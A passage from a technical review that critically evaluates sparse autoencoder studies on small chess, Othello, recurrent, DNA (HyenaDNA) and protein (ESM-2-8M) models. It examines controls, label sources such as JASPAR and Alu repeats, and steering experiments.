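| Autoencoder, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents correspond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a latent reliably indicates the knight but misses every board where the knight is on f3 and the pawn is elsewhere. Several of these latents together can cover most boards with the knight on f3. The chess figures are less certain than the Othello ones because an appendix gives lower best scores of 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

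The near-zero reconstruction scores with random weights show that the piece positions come from training. For other chess properties, the comparison is less reassuring. These are F1 scores for the best probe or latent:

| Chess property | Probe, trained model | Latent, trained model | Latent, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
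| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

One latent detects queens with an F1 of 0.96, only slightly above the 0.93 obtained with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some properties correlate with the move number or with simple patterns in the notation. For giving check on the next move, the latents do no better than with random weights, but a probe detects the property with an F1 of 0.93 in the trained model and only 0.19 in the random one, so the model had learned the property and the autoencoder almost entirely missed it.

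The choice of labels also affects the score. After the first layer, the chess model has very little information about the board, and an autoencoder there scored 0.01 on board reconstruction. When Karvonen and colleagues also counted pieces still on their starting squares, the score rose to 0.52, because early in a game the position in the text is enough to guess most of the board. They left those pieces out of their main results.

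Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved coverage and board reconstruction but made no clear difference to loss recovered at a given L0. Without knowing the features in advance, the researchers would have had no reason to prefer the larger dictionary.

Sparse autoencoders have produced widely varying results on Othello models. Huben and colleagues found only 9 of 180 board features (cited in Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight types of autoencoder on an Othello model, all with 8,192 latents and similar sparsity. Their board-reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, while a linear probe identified the state of each square with 99.4% accuracy. A poor score from one type of autoencoder therefore reveals little about the Othello model.

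Cao and colleagues also tested whether latents help to detect illegal moves. They measured the distance between activation vectors on consecutive turns and found that it tended to be unusually small for illegal moves. They reported AUROC, the probability that a random illegal move gets a higher score than a random legal one (guessing gives 0.5). AUROC was about 0.68 for the original activations and 0.75 for the latents of the best autoencoder. A probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94.

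The correct features are less certain in a board game than in artificial data. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues in which a version of the Othello model, trained on championship games, could predict different moves for the same board depending on the opening that led to it. A probe may therefore read the board correctly even if the model doesn't use it consistently.

What a model should represent is also known when it is trained on sequences from a simple process. Cao and colleagues cite work on transformers trained on hidden Markov processes, in which an unseen state changes at random and affects each symbol. These transformers represent the probabilities of all the hidden states as a point in a continuous region. Linear methods can read that point, but it doesn't divide naturally into properties that are either present or absent, so a list of mostly inactive latents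 is a poor fit for it.

### A code that uses magnitude instead of direction

All of these tests look for features that have their own directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks that store information differently. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector, the hidden state. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. The smallest networks, with widths of 48 and 64, repeated 95% and 97% of sequences perfectly, and the larger ones made almost no errors.

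Csordás and colleagues first tested whether each position in the sequence has its own part of the hidden state. They learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then ran the network on two sequences, replaced the dimensions for some positions in one run with those from the other, and checked whether the network output the correct mixture of the two. When this failed on smaller networks, they tried the same test with pairs of neighbouring tokens. The first two rows below give the share of correct outputs.

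| Method | Width 48 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dimensions for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Separate dimensions for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changing a token at its own scale | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two smallest networks could do the task, but neither linear method could find how. The explanation came from their gates. A GRU updates its hidden state $h_t$ by

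$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the new content, $z_t$ is a list of gate values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In the network of width 1,024, different gates closed sharply at different times, so each group of dimensions kept the token it held when its gates closed. In the network of width 64, all the gates closed gradually together. Each new token entered the same dimensions at a smaller scale than the one before.

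To repeat the sequence, the network first outputs the token with the largest scale. It then receives that token back as input and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the next token with the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off tokens one at a time, like layers.

A small example shows why a method that looks for directions misses this. Suppose two tokens, A and B, have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA becomes $(1.01, 0.10)$. The first coordinate is always 1.11 minus the second, and the second coordinate of each possible sequence is as follows.

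| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

All eight vectors lie on one straight line. A latent with a standard encoder is on when the input is far enough along some direction, so it can only pick out the vectors on one side of a single cut-off. That works for "the first token is B", with a cut-off at 0.5. But "the second token is B" is true at 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 and 1.11, and false at 0, 0.01, 1.00 and 1.01. No cut-off separates the two groups, so no such latent can represent that property, however large the dictionary. Several latents together could tell these eight sequences apart, but nine positions and 30 tokens allow about 20 trillion full-length sequences.

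If all eight sequences are equally common, an autoencoder that captured only the first token would explain 99% of the variance in this example, so the reconstruction error would barely show that it had missed the other tokens.

Csordás and colleagues showed that the information was there by changing it. They learned a vector $E$ for each token and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, and replaced one token with another by adding the scaled difference to the hidden state:

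$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The scale's main part, $\gamma^j$, changes exponentially with position, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned. If the onion explanation is right, the network should repeat the original sequence with only that token changed. At width 64 it did so 87% of the time (last row of the earlier table). With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1, accuracy fell to 21%, so the exponential scale was essential.

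They also trained probes to read the sequence from the hidden state at width 64. A linear probe and a small neural network trained to read all the positions at once both failed. Probes succeeded when they read one token, removed it and then read the next, and one designed around the onion structure was 98% accurate. The probe had to follow the same order of steps as the network, so nonlinearity alone was not enough.

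The method of changing tokens also works on large networks that have separate dimensions for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the smallest networks use one is this success combined with the failure of the linear methods.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use the onion code to save space. Separate directions for every token at every position would require about 300 directions in 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30. But lack of space can't be the whole reason, because networks of the same size solved the task with linear representations when they were trained without feeding each output back as the next input. The architecture could therefore store the sequence in directions, and the training set-up determined whether it did.

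It is unclear how common onion codes are. They suit recall in a fixed order but can't serve as a general memory. Csordás and colleagues expect them in other gated recurrent networks but didn't test transformers. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found that in transformers with billions of parameters, swapping the directions of two activation vectors disturbed the output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. That makes a code based on a vector's total length unlikely in those models. An onion code is still possible, because it depends on the relative sizes of parts within one vector, which stay the same when the whole vector is rescaled.

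### When recovery succeeds

A sparse autoencoder has the best chance of recovering the known features when the subject model gives each property its own direction and few properties are present at once. Board games fit the first condition better than the second, since the board in the middle of an Othello game holds dozens of discs, many of which affect which moves are legal. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in an Othello model of width 128, the L0 (the average number of active latents) in later MLP layers sometimes came close to 128, compared with typically 10 to 20 for the 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied. Cao and colleagues set their target L0 at 219, the average for the best-scoring version of each autoencoder type, in a model of width only 512.

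The Othello model has 512 dimensions, more than enough for the board's 192 properties (each of the 64 squares can be empty, the player's or the opponent's). The difficulty probably comes from the autoencoder's training, which favours few active latents. The autoencoder can activate fewer latents by using one for a common arrangement of five discs instead of one for each disc. This would explain why Karvonen and colleagues found high board reconstruction but modest coverage. A researcher who expects one latent per property would underestimate what such a model has learned.

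Making the dictionary too large is safer than making it too small, because extra latents mostly become duplicates, which are easy to recognise, while a shortage can produce mixtures that look like real features. Researchers can also measure L0 and compare it with the width. Reconstruction error may not reveal that an autoencoder has missed a property that accounts for little of the variance or has no direction of its own. A supervised probe can catch some of these misses, as it did for possible checks in chess. In the smallest recurrent networks, ordinary probes failed too, and Csordás and colleagues found the encoding only by examining how the gates worked.

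## Sparse autoencoders on small DNA models

Nobody knows in advance everything a DNA model should learn, so Guan and colleagues compared their latents with labels from a database. What their result means depends heavily on how the database's curators produced those labels.

### The HyenaDNA study

HyenaDNA-small-32k reads DNA one letter at a time and predicts the next letter from the ones before it. It almost certainly has 3.3 million parameters. *HyenaDNA* (2023), the paper that introduced this family of models, gives that figure for a network with four layers and a width of 256. The figure of 6.6 million is for an eight-layer version that reads up to a million letters. The weights of that version would need a much larger file than LongSafari's copy of the small model.

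Guan and colleagues ran the model on 32,000-letter sequences from the human reference genome and recorded the activations in its third layer. They shuffled the activations so that those from the same sequence rarely shared a training batch. Their autoencoder had 8,192 latents, 32 times the layer's width, and they trained it with an L1 penalty of 0.1.

For labels, Guan and colleagues used binding sites for transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help turn genes on or off. Each transcription factor tends to bind to a short pattern of letters, called a motif. The labels came from JASPAR, a public database of motifs, and covered chromosome 14, a good choice because HyenaDNA's developers had kept chromosomes 14 and X out of the training data. Guan and colleagues filtered the labels by motif frequency and statistical confidence, then marked every letter inside a site as positive.

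The autoencoder had latents for each of the four letters. Latent 357, for example, peaked at the cytosines throughout a 500-letter stretch of chromosome 14. These latents had high precision, but their recall varied, probably because a dictionary with 8,192 latents has room for many cytosine latents, each for cytosine in a different context. Each one would activate only on cytosines but would miss those that the others covered.

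They also named three motifs that matched latents, again with fairly high precision and variable recall. They concluded from this that even compact models effectively capture the binding preferences of transcription factors, and attributed the variable recall to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory DNA.

A simpler explanation is that HyenaDNA reads DNA in only one direction. At the first letter of a motif, it hasn't yet processed the rest, so a latent usually can't detect that a motif has begun. Suppose a latent recognises a 16-letter motif perfectly but needs the first 12 letters to do so. It can then be active only on the last five letters (the 12th to the 16th), so its recall is 5/16, or 31%, even though its precision is 100%. If eight letters are enough, recall rises to 56%. We can therefore expect recall to vary even among perfect motif detectors, so the variation reveals little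 about regulatory DNA.

### Where the binding-site labels come from

The labels on chromosome 14 come from JASPAR, which scans the genome for strings of letters that resemble each motif. They are not direct measurements of where a transcription factor attaches to DNA in living cells, though researchers can make such measurements. The motifs themselves usually come from experiments. The three that Guan and colleagues named came from ChIP-seq, a method that collects and sequences the pieces of DNA to which a protein has attached.

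JASPAR stores each motif as a table that counts how often each letter occurs at each position. A scan turns the counts into frequencies $f_i$ and scores a string $s$ by adding up one number per position:

$$S = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{f_i(s_i)}{0.25}$$

The 0.25 is the frequency each letter would have if all four were equally common. A letter that is common at its position raises the score, and a rare one lowers it. In JASPAR's table for the protein MEF2A, the fifth letter is A in 14,680 of 16,162 sequences, so an A there adds 1.86, while a C, which occurs only 141 times, subtracts 4.84. The scan then rescales the score so that the worst possible string gets 0 and the best gets 1. JASPAR keeps strings that score at least 0.8 and have a p-value below 0.05.

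These criteria are loose. JASPAR's human track has more than 12 billion predicted sites, about four for every letter of the genome. Guan and colleagues removed the weaker matches, but whether a site gets a label still depends only on the 10 to 16 letters it contains. The score is a sum of one number per letter, so a single filter sliding along the sequence can reproduce the labels exactly, with no information about cells, proteins or neighbouring genes.

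A latent that detects the right string would therefore match the label whether or not the protein binds there. The match is evidence that the layer carries information about that string, but not that HyenaDNA distinguishes working binding sites from identical strings that do nothing.

### The three motifs all resemble one common repeat

About a tenth of the human genome is copies of a sequence called Alu, which is roughly 300 letters long. In *Alu elements contain many binding sites for transcription factors* (2006), Polak and Domany put the number of copies at over a million and found dozens of possible binding sites in the consensus sequence, which has the most common letter at each position.

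Guan and colleagues' three motifs all closely match parts of the Alu consensus. The first motif comes from JASPAR's *Detailed information of matrix profile MA1596.1*, and the other two come from the pages for MA2121.1 and MA0052.5. The table gives the most common letter at each position of the motif. The first two Alu strings are from the strand opposite the one usually written.

| Profile | Protein | Most common letters | String in Alu | Letters that agree |
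|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA1596.1 | ZNF460 | GCCTCAGCCTCCCGAG | GCCTCAGCCTCCCGAG | 16 of 16 |
| MA2121.1 | ZNF213 | GCCCAGGCTGCG | GCCCAGGCTGGA | 10 of 12 |
| MA0052.5 | MEF2A | CTAAAAATAG | CTAAAAATAC | 9 of 10 |

The mismatches are at positions where the motif allows more than one base. The Alu string for MEF2A still scores about 0.94 on the rescaled measure, well above JASPAR's cut-off of 0.8.

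All three latents may therefore respond to Alu. Learning this sequence would help a model predict the next letter, since recognising a copy makes the following letters much easier to predict. Storing its 300 letters takes at most 600 bits, about 0.01% of what 3.3 million parameters could hold at 2 bits each. Testing on chromosome 14 doesn't rule this out, because Alu copies occur on every chromosome, including those in the training data.

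One way to check is to score the latents separately inside and outside Alu copies. A motif detector should also activate on the motif outside Alu, and an Alu detector should activate on parts of Alu without the motif. Guan and colleagues don't report this comparison, so either explanation could be correct.

An Alu latent would have some biological meaning. *Nuclear Receptor HNF4α Binding Sequences are Widespread in Alu Repeats* reports that a transcription factor bound 66 of 200 Alu-derived sequences in a laboratory test. But a model that learns one very common sequence has learned much less than one that learns the binding preferences of many transcription factors.

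### Missing comparisons

Guan and colleagues report no randomised control, and such a control is especially important for repeats. At the same point in each Alu copy, the network has just processed nearly the same letters. Even with random weights, it could produce similar activation vectors there, although differences in the more distant DNA would make them somewhat less similar. An autoencoder could then reduce its loss by giving these frequent vectors their own latent, even though the network had learned nothing.

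They also don't compare the latents with the layer's own 256 dimensions. If one of those dimensions detected the ZNF460 string just as well, the autoencoder would have added nothing for that motif. In such a comparison, the best of 8,192 latents is more likely to match a label by luck than the best of 256 dimensions. Choosing the matches on one part of the chromosome and scoring them on another would reduce this problem.

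They also report no interventions, such as raising the ZNF460 latent partway through the motif and checking whether the model's confidence in the remaining letters increases. They don't give L0, variance explained or the number of dead latents, so it is unclear how sparse the dictionary was or how much of the layer's activity it captured.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that the third layer of a model with about 3 million parameters contains enough information about recent letters for an autoencoder to pick out a few specific strings. It is unknown whether training produced these representations, or whether they concern binding sites in general.

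### Autoencoders on larger DNA models

Other researchers have run some of these checks, but on much larger models. *Decode-gLM* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to several sizes of Nucleotide Transformer, a family of DNA models whose larger members have 500 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Across all layers and sizes, the latents matched more than 100 kinds of functional annotation. This total combines all the sizes, so it doesn't show how much a smaller model loses. The researchers also probed a randomly initialised model and confirmed that the features came from training. They used a latent for antibiotic resistance to steer the model towards a known resistance mutation in a bacterial ribosomal gene.

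One of their findings shows how a latent can reflect a particular memorised sequence. Some latents matched regulatory DNA from viruses, including an enhancer (a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity) from cytomegalovirus, even though the developers had excluded viral genomes from the training data. The researchers traced this to contamination in the reference databases, so the model had learned these sequences from its training data, much as HyenaDNA may have learned Alu.

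*Hidden State Genomics* (2026) trained autoencoders on all 24 layers of a 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer and found that matches between latents and regulatory annotations were inconsistent from layer to layer. Guan and colleagues studied only one layer of HyenaDNA, so their three motifs may not be typical of its other layers. The *Hidden State Genomics* researchers judged the annotation matches insufficient for causal conclusions. They instead compared DNA that binds the cancer drug cisplatin with DNA that doesn't, and changed individual latents to see how a binding classifier's predictions shifted. Some latents could eliminate the predictive signal, while others had additive effects. The paper concludes that the model represents fine details of sequence and conservation better than complex regulatory rules.

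The broadest results come from Evo 2, a model with 7 billion or 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes latents for the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene's RNA that cells keep and cut out), transcription factor motifs, elements of protein structure, and viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. An exon-intron boundary or a viral insertion is harder to reduce to one short string than a JASPAR site, so latents for them are better evidence of abstract features.

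*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares latents with raw activations, which the HyenaDNA study did not do. Evo 2's latents were more interpretable than its raw activations on 42 of 55 genomic concepts, and 26 of these had an F1 above 0.7. The raw activations did at least as well on the other 13, so the advantage might not hold in a smaller model. The latents also matched human annotations better when the researchers trained the autoencoder on several species and on longer sequences. Guan and colleagues used the human genome alone, so their autoencoder might have missed features that HyenaDNA had learned.

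Evo 2's scores are not directly comparable with HyenaDNA's because Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* uses Simon and Zou's lenient domain-level F1, while Guan and colleagues measured recall letter by letter. Goodfire also found Evo 2 considerably harder to steer than a text model and saw only early signs of success.

### Testing DNA models without autoencoders

Another method also provides evidence that small DNA models learn motifs. In *DART-Eval*, Patel, Singhal and colleagues (2024) inserted each of the motifs of 1,443 transcription factors into neutral DNA, then did the same with shuffled versions. All the models they tested, including a HyenaDNA with 6.6 million parameters, assigned a higher likelihood to the real version of most motifs. This is stronger evidence than the latents provide, because the surrounding DNA was artificial and the shuffled motifs contained the same letters. Accuracy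 varied widely between motifs, though, and Patel and colleagues suspect that the models mainly learn those that occur often in the genome.

The same models did poorly when Patel and colleagues used activations instead of likelihoods. They averaged the final layer's activations over the whole sequence and tested whether a real motif changed this average more than a shuffled one. For most motifs, accuracy was between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. A ten-letter motif makes up only about 3% of a 350-letter sequence, so averaging could hide a signal that is clear at individual letters, and the result doesn't contradict Guan and colleagues.

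More serious doubts come from comparisons with the plain DNA sequence. Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, trained simple convolutional networks to predict where ten transcription factors bind in human cells, using ChIP-seq measurements. Some networks received activations from a DNA model, and others received the one-hot sequence, which represents each letter as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The one-hot networks did slightly better than those given activations from HyenaDNA, Nucleotide Transformer or DNABERT2. Networks given activations from GPN, a custom-trained model, occasionally did better than the one-hot networks.

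Tang and colleagues conclude that the activations probably don't encode motifs explicitly but preserve enough of the sequence for another network to learn them. In a further control, they used Nucleotide Transformer's single-vector summary of each sequence. For nine of the ten proteins, this vector was about as useful as the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring letters.

Patel and colleagues found a similar tie when they tested models on distinguishing regulatory DNA from shuffled copies. A classifier trained on HyenaDNA's activations was 84.7% accurate, and a similar network trained on the raw sequence was 84.6% accurate. HyenaDNA may still have motif features, because a convolutional network with enough labelled examples can learn the motifs itself and would gain little from features that already encode them.

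The HyenaDNA developers compared their 1.6-million-parameter model with an identical network that had no pretraining, which isolates the effect of pretraining more directly. They trained both on each task, adjusting all the weights. Scores for the first four tasks are correlations between predicted and true classes, multiplied by 100, and those for the last two are F1 scores.

| Task | No pretraining | Pretrained on human DNA |
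|---|---|---|
| Yeast histone mark H3K4me3 | 40.2 | 61.2 |
| Yeast histone mark H3K14ac | 48.0 | 66.3 |
| Yeast histone H3 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| Enhancers | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| All promoters | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| All splice sites | 97.3 | 97.9 |

Histone marks are chemical changes to the proteins that DNA wraps around. The large gains on two yeast histone marks came from a model trained only on human DNA. Yeast has no Alu repeats, so even a very small DNA model learns something more general than common human repeats. Tang and colleagues suspect that pretraining helps mostly by providing a good starting point built from low-level sequence statistics, which would be compatible with these gains. Pretraining doesn't always help, and *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) cites work in which randomly initialised DNA models sometimes matched or beat pretrained ones.

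Methods that change the input give more favourable results. *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* measures how replacing one letter changes a model's predictions at other positions. The resulting maps accurately identified regulatory motifs and pairs of letters that touch in folded RNA. They also revealed serious limitations in several architectures, so success with one DNA model doesn't guarantee success with another.

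Size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Tang and colleagues report that HyenaDNA consistently outperformed larger general-purpose DNA models on their benchmarks, although all of them did badly on some tasks. In a liver cell line, HyenaDNA's predictions of the effects of single-letter mutations had a correlation of 0.064 with the measured effects. The correlations for the two 2.5-billion-parameter versions of Nucleotide Transformer were only 0.125 and 0.112, while Enformer, which was trained on laboratory measurements of gene regulation, reached 0.510.

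*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) attributes such weaknesses to DNA itself. The next letter is much harder to predict from context than the next word in a text, so trained models make uncertain predictions that differ from one model to another, and they make little use of relationships between tokens. If that is right, a small DNA model may lack a regulatory feature because training did little to encourage learning it, even though the model had the capacity to represent it.

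## Sparse autoencoders on small protein models

Researchers have tested the protein model ESM-2-8M more thoroughly than HyenaDNA. It was trained to predict hidden amino acids from those on both sides, so a latent can detect a motif from its first position, which HyenaDNA's latents usually can't do. The protein labels are also better. They come from Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of UniProt, which records where a protein's binding sites and domains are (a domain is a section that folds, and often works, as a unit). Many domains are hundreds of amino acids long and vary from protein to protein, so no single short string can reproduce their labels as one can for a JASPAR site.

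### The InterPLM study

Simon and Zou ran ESM-2-8M on 5 million proteins and recorded its activations after each of its six layers. They trained autoencoders with 10,240 latents, 32 times the layers' width of 320. For each layer, they tried 20 combinations of settings and kept the autoencoder whose latents best matched Swiss-Prot annotations, so their results show roughly the best match this type of autoencoder can achieve.

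They turned Swiss-Prot's annotations into 433 yes-or-no concepts and labelled every amino acid in 50,000 proteins. They used half of the proteins to pair latents with concepts and the other half to check the pairs. A pair counted as a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 on both halves.

Because they counted recall by domain, a latent that finds every domain has an F1 above 0.5 as long as its precision is above one third. Nearly two-thirds of its activity can therefore fall outside the label. A latent is still unlikely to reach this score by luck, because a randomly active latent would have a precision equal to the label's frequency, and very few labels cover a third of all amino acids.

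The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

| | Latents, trained model | Layer's own dimensions | Latents, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units tested per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Units that match a concept | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Share of units | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Different concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

Simon and Zou also say that fewer than 20% of latents across layers have a Swiss-Prot label. This is presumably an average, since the best layer reaches 25%. These figures come from the 2024 preprint, and the version that *Nature Methods* published in October 2025 may differ. For example, *From conservation scores to language models* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives 2,309 for ESM-2 instead of 2,548. In the abstract of a revised preprint, Simon and Zou refer to hundreds of concepts and report that the 650-million-parameter version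 of ESM-2 captures substantially more of them than the small one.

About two-thirds of the matched concepts are types of domain. The others include zinc fingers, disulfide bonds (links between two cysteines) and the signals that send a protein to the mitochondria. Each concept has about 18 matching latents on average, and some of them divide the concept into finer parts. For instance, three latents for protein kinases, a large family of enzymes, activate at slightly different places around the site where the reaction happens.

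### Do the matches show superposition?

Simon and Zou consider the difference between 2,548 latents and 46 neurons strong evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition. But the autoencoder has 32 times as many units as the layer has dimensions, so a large difference in counts is expected. The difference is much smaller as a share of the units tested, at 25% of latents and 14% of neurons.

The number of different concepts is a better comparison, and it is much higher for the latents (143) than for the neurons (15). This difference doesn't show superposition, though, because Simon and Zou's "neurons" are dimensions of the residual stream, not hidden units of the MLP block, and there is little reason to expect a network's features to line up with those dimensions. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores two features in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are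 perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but each dimension still responds to both features. A layer with 320 dimensions likewise has room for 143 concepts in perpendicular directions.

The scoring also disadvantaged the dimensions. Simon and Zou rescaled each dimension so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1, then counted it as on when it was above a threshold. A dimension that became strongly negative whenever a concept was present would not be counted as detecting that concept.

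ESM-2 may well use superposition, since the latents distinguish many more things than the 143 labels do. But the comparison shows only that the directions the autoencoder found are more useful than the layer's own coordinates.

### The control with shuffled weights

In the randomised control model, latents matched individual amino acids but none of the Swiss-Prot concepts. Simon and Zou tried only six combinations of settings per layer for this model instead of 20, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from thousands of matches to none.

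An autoencoder apparently can't pick out a kinase domain from a shuffled ESM-2 network. Training must therefore have produced the representations behind the matches in the trained network, and an architecture with 8 million parameters must be able to hold them. HyenaDNA's latents have not been checked this way.

### What a matching label leaves open

A latent that matches the label "protein kinase" could be detecting either the chemistry of a kinase or sequences that resemble other kinases. Related proteins share both their function and much of their sequence, so a match with the label doesn't show which one the latent detects. Simon and Zou divided their proteins at random, so close relatives could end up in both halves. A latent that recognised one family's typical sequence would then pass the check on the second half.

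The same issue affects one of the study's suggested uses, finding missing labels. One latent is active at a single position in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active on one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the motif. Cases like this mean that some apparent false positives are correct, so measured precision can be too low. But reviewers of Simon and Zou's preprint on PREreview pointed out that BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, could probably have supplied the missing labels. They also asked whether latents for functional sites change in related proteins that have lost the function.

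*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) examines how latents that matched functional labels respond when a single amino acid in a protein is changed. The more positions at which the change silenced such a latent, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory tests, although the researchers used none of those measurements in training. A latent that only recognised the protein's family would probably not track the effects of single mutations so closely. However, damaging mutations tend to be the ones that make a protein look least like its relatives, so it remains hard to tell whether these latents detect function or family resemblance.

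Most latents have no label. To describe them, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of proteins on which a latent was active to different degrees, along with database entries about those proteins. Claude wrote a description and used it to predict the latent's highest activation in other proteins. Across 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. How well a latent matched Swiss-Prot was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well Claude could describe it, so the unlabelled latents are not just noise. But Claude was given each protein's name and family and had to predict only one number per protein. A good score may therefore show only that a latent is active in a certain family, not what it detects there.

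### Steering glycine

A latent's match with a label also doesn't show whether ESM-2 uses the information. Simon and Zou tested this with collagen-like sequences, in which every third amino acid is glycine. They chose three latents that are active on this repeating pattern. In a short sequence with a glycine in second place and a hidden amino acid three places later, they increased the activations of the three latents at the first glycine only.

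When the researchers raised latents for a repeating glycine pattern at one position, ESM-2's predicted probability of glycine rose both there and at the hidden position. Three latents for glycine in general, two of which matched it almost perfectly (F1 of 0.99 or higher), affected only the position where they were raised. In a longer sequence, the repeating-pattern latents affected several later repeats, with the effect fading out around the fifth.

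This is convincing because Simon and Zou didn't change the hidden position, so the later layers must have used the change at one position to predict another. The two kinds of glycine latent would look similar if researchers checked only whether they were active on glycine, but their effects differed and matched their descriptions. However, the test covered only a few short sequences, and a repeat of every third letter is one of the simplest patterns in proteins. *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models Through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a separate study of ESM-2-8M, linked latents to more complex annotations, such as binding sites and the parts of a protein that cross a cell membrane. It also used latents to guide the generation of new sequences.

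### More active latents than dimensions

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, asked whether ESM-2-8M's latents correspond to local shapes in a protein. They trained new autoencoders on layers 2, 4 and 6, again with 10,240 latents. For each amino acid, they used 44 numbers to describe the stretch from ten positions before it to ten after it. Most of these measure the shape of the protein's backbone, such as its curvature and twist, and a few describe which kinds of amino acid are nearby. They then trained a classifier for each latent to predict from these numbers where the latent is active.

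They scored the classifiers by PR-AUC, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Guessing at random gives a score equal to the share of positions where the latent is on, about 0.01 here. To test for significance, they shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times and checked whether the real score was higher than the shuffled ones.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
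|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per amino acid (L0) | 335 | 252 | 727 |
| L0 as a share of the layer's width | 105% | 79% | 227% |
| L0 as a share of the dictionary | 3.3% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Variance explained | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| Latents significantly linked to shape | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Linked latents with PR-AUC above 0.3 | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| Linked latents with PR-AUC above 0.6 | 2% | 6% | 2% |

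The L0 values are very high for a layer with only 320 dimensions. A list of 320 numbers describes an activation vector exactly, but the layer 2 autoencoder uses 335 active latents on average and still misses 8% of the variance. When more latents are active than there are dimensions, many different combinations of them add up to the same vector, so the autoencoder's combination is only one of many possible ways to break it into parts.

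The high L0 probably comes from how Setlur and colleagues chose their autoencoders. They searched for the settings with the best loss recovered, which favours a weak sparsity penalty. Of the three layers, layer 6 had the weakest penalty and the most active latents.

These autoencoders are still sparse in that each latent is off for 93% to 97% of amino acids on average, so it can still pick out a particular kind of site. But they don't break each activation vector into a short list of parts, and nobody could understand what ESM-2 represents at one position by reading through 727 latents.

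The average L0 values may overstate how many latents are meaningfully active, because L0 includes every non-zero latent, however small its value. Dividing the total activation by L0 gives an average of only 0.07 per active latent in layer 2, 0.16 in layer 4 and 0.03 in layer 6. To train their classifiers, Setlur and colleagues counted a latent as on only for the top fifth of its non-zero values. By that standard, about 50 to 145 latents would be on at once, which is more manageable but still a lot for a layer of this width.

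It is unclear whether the InterPLM autoencoders have the same problem. Simon and Zou used the same design and similar penalties, but much lower learning rates. They selected autoencoders by how well they matched labels. They report the loss recovered for each layer (98.4% to 100%) but not L0.

### How strong the link with shape is

Local shape was significantly linked to 84% to 94% of all latents, but it predicted the activity of most of them poorly. Even in layer 4, which had the best results, only 18% of the linked latents had a PR-AUC above 0.3.

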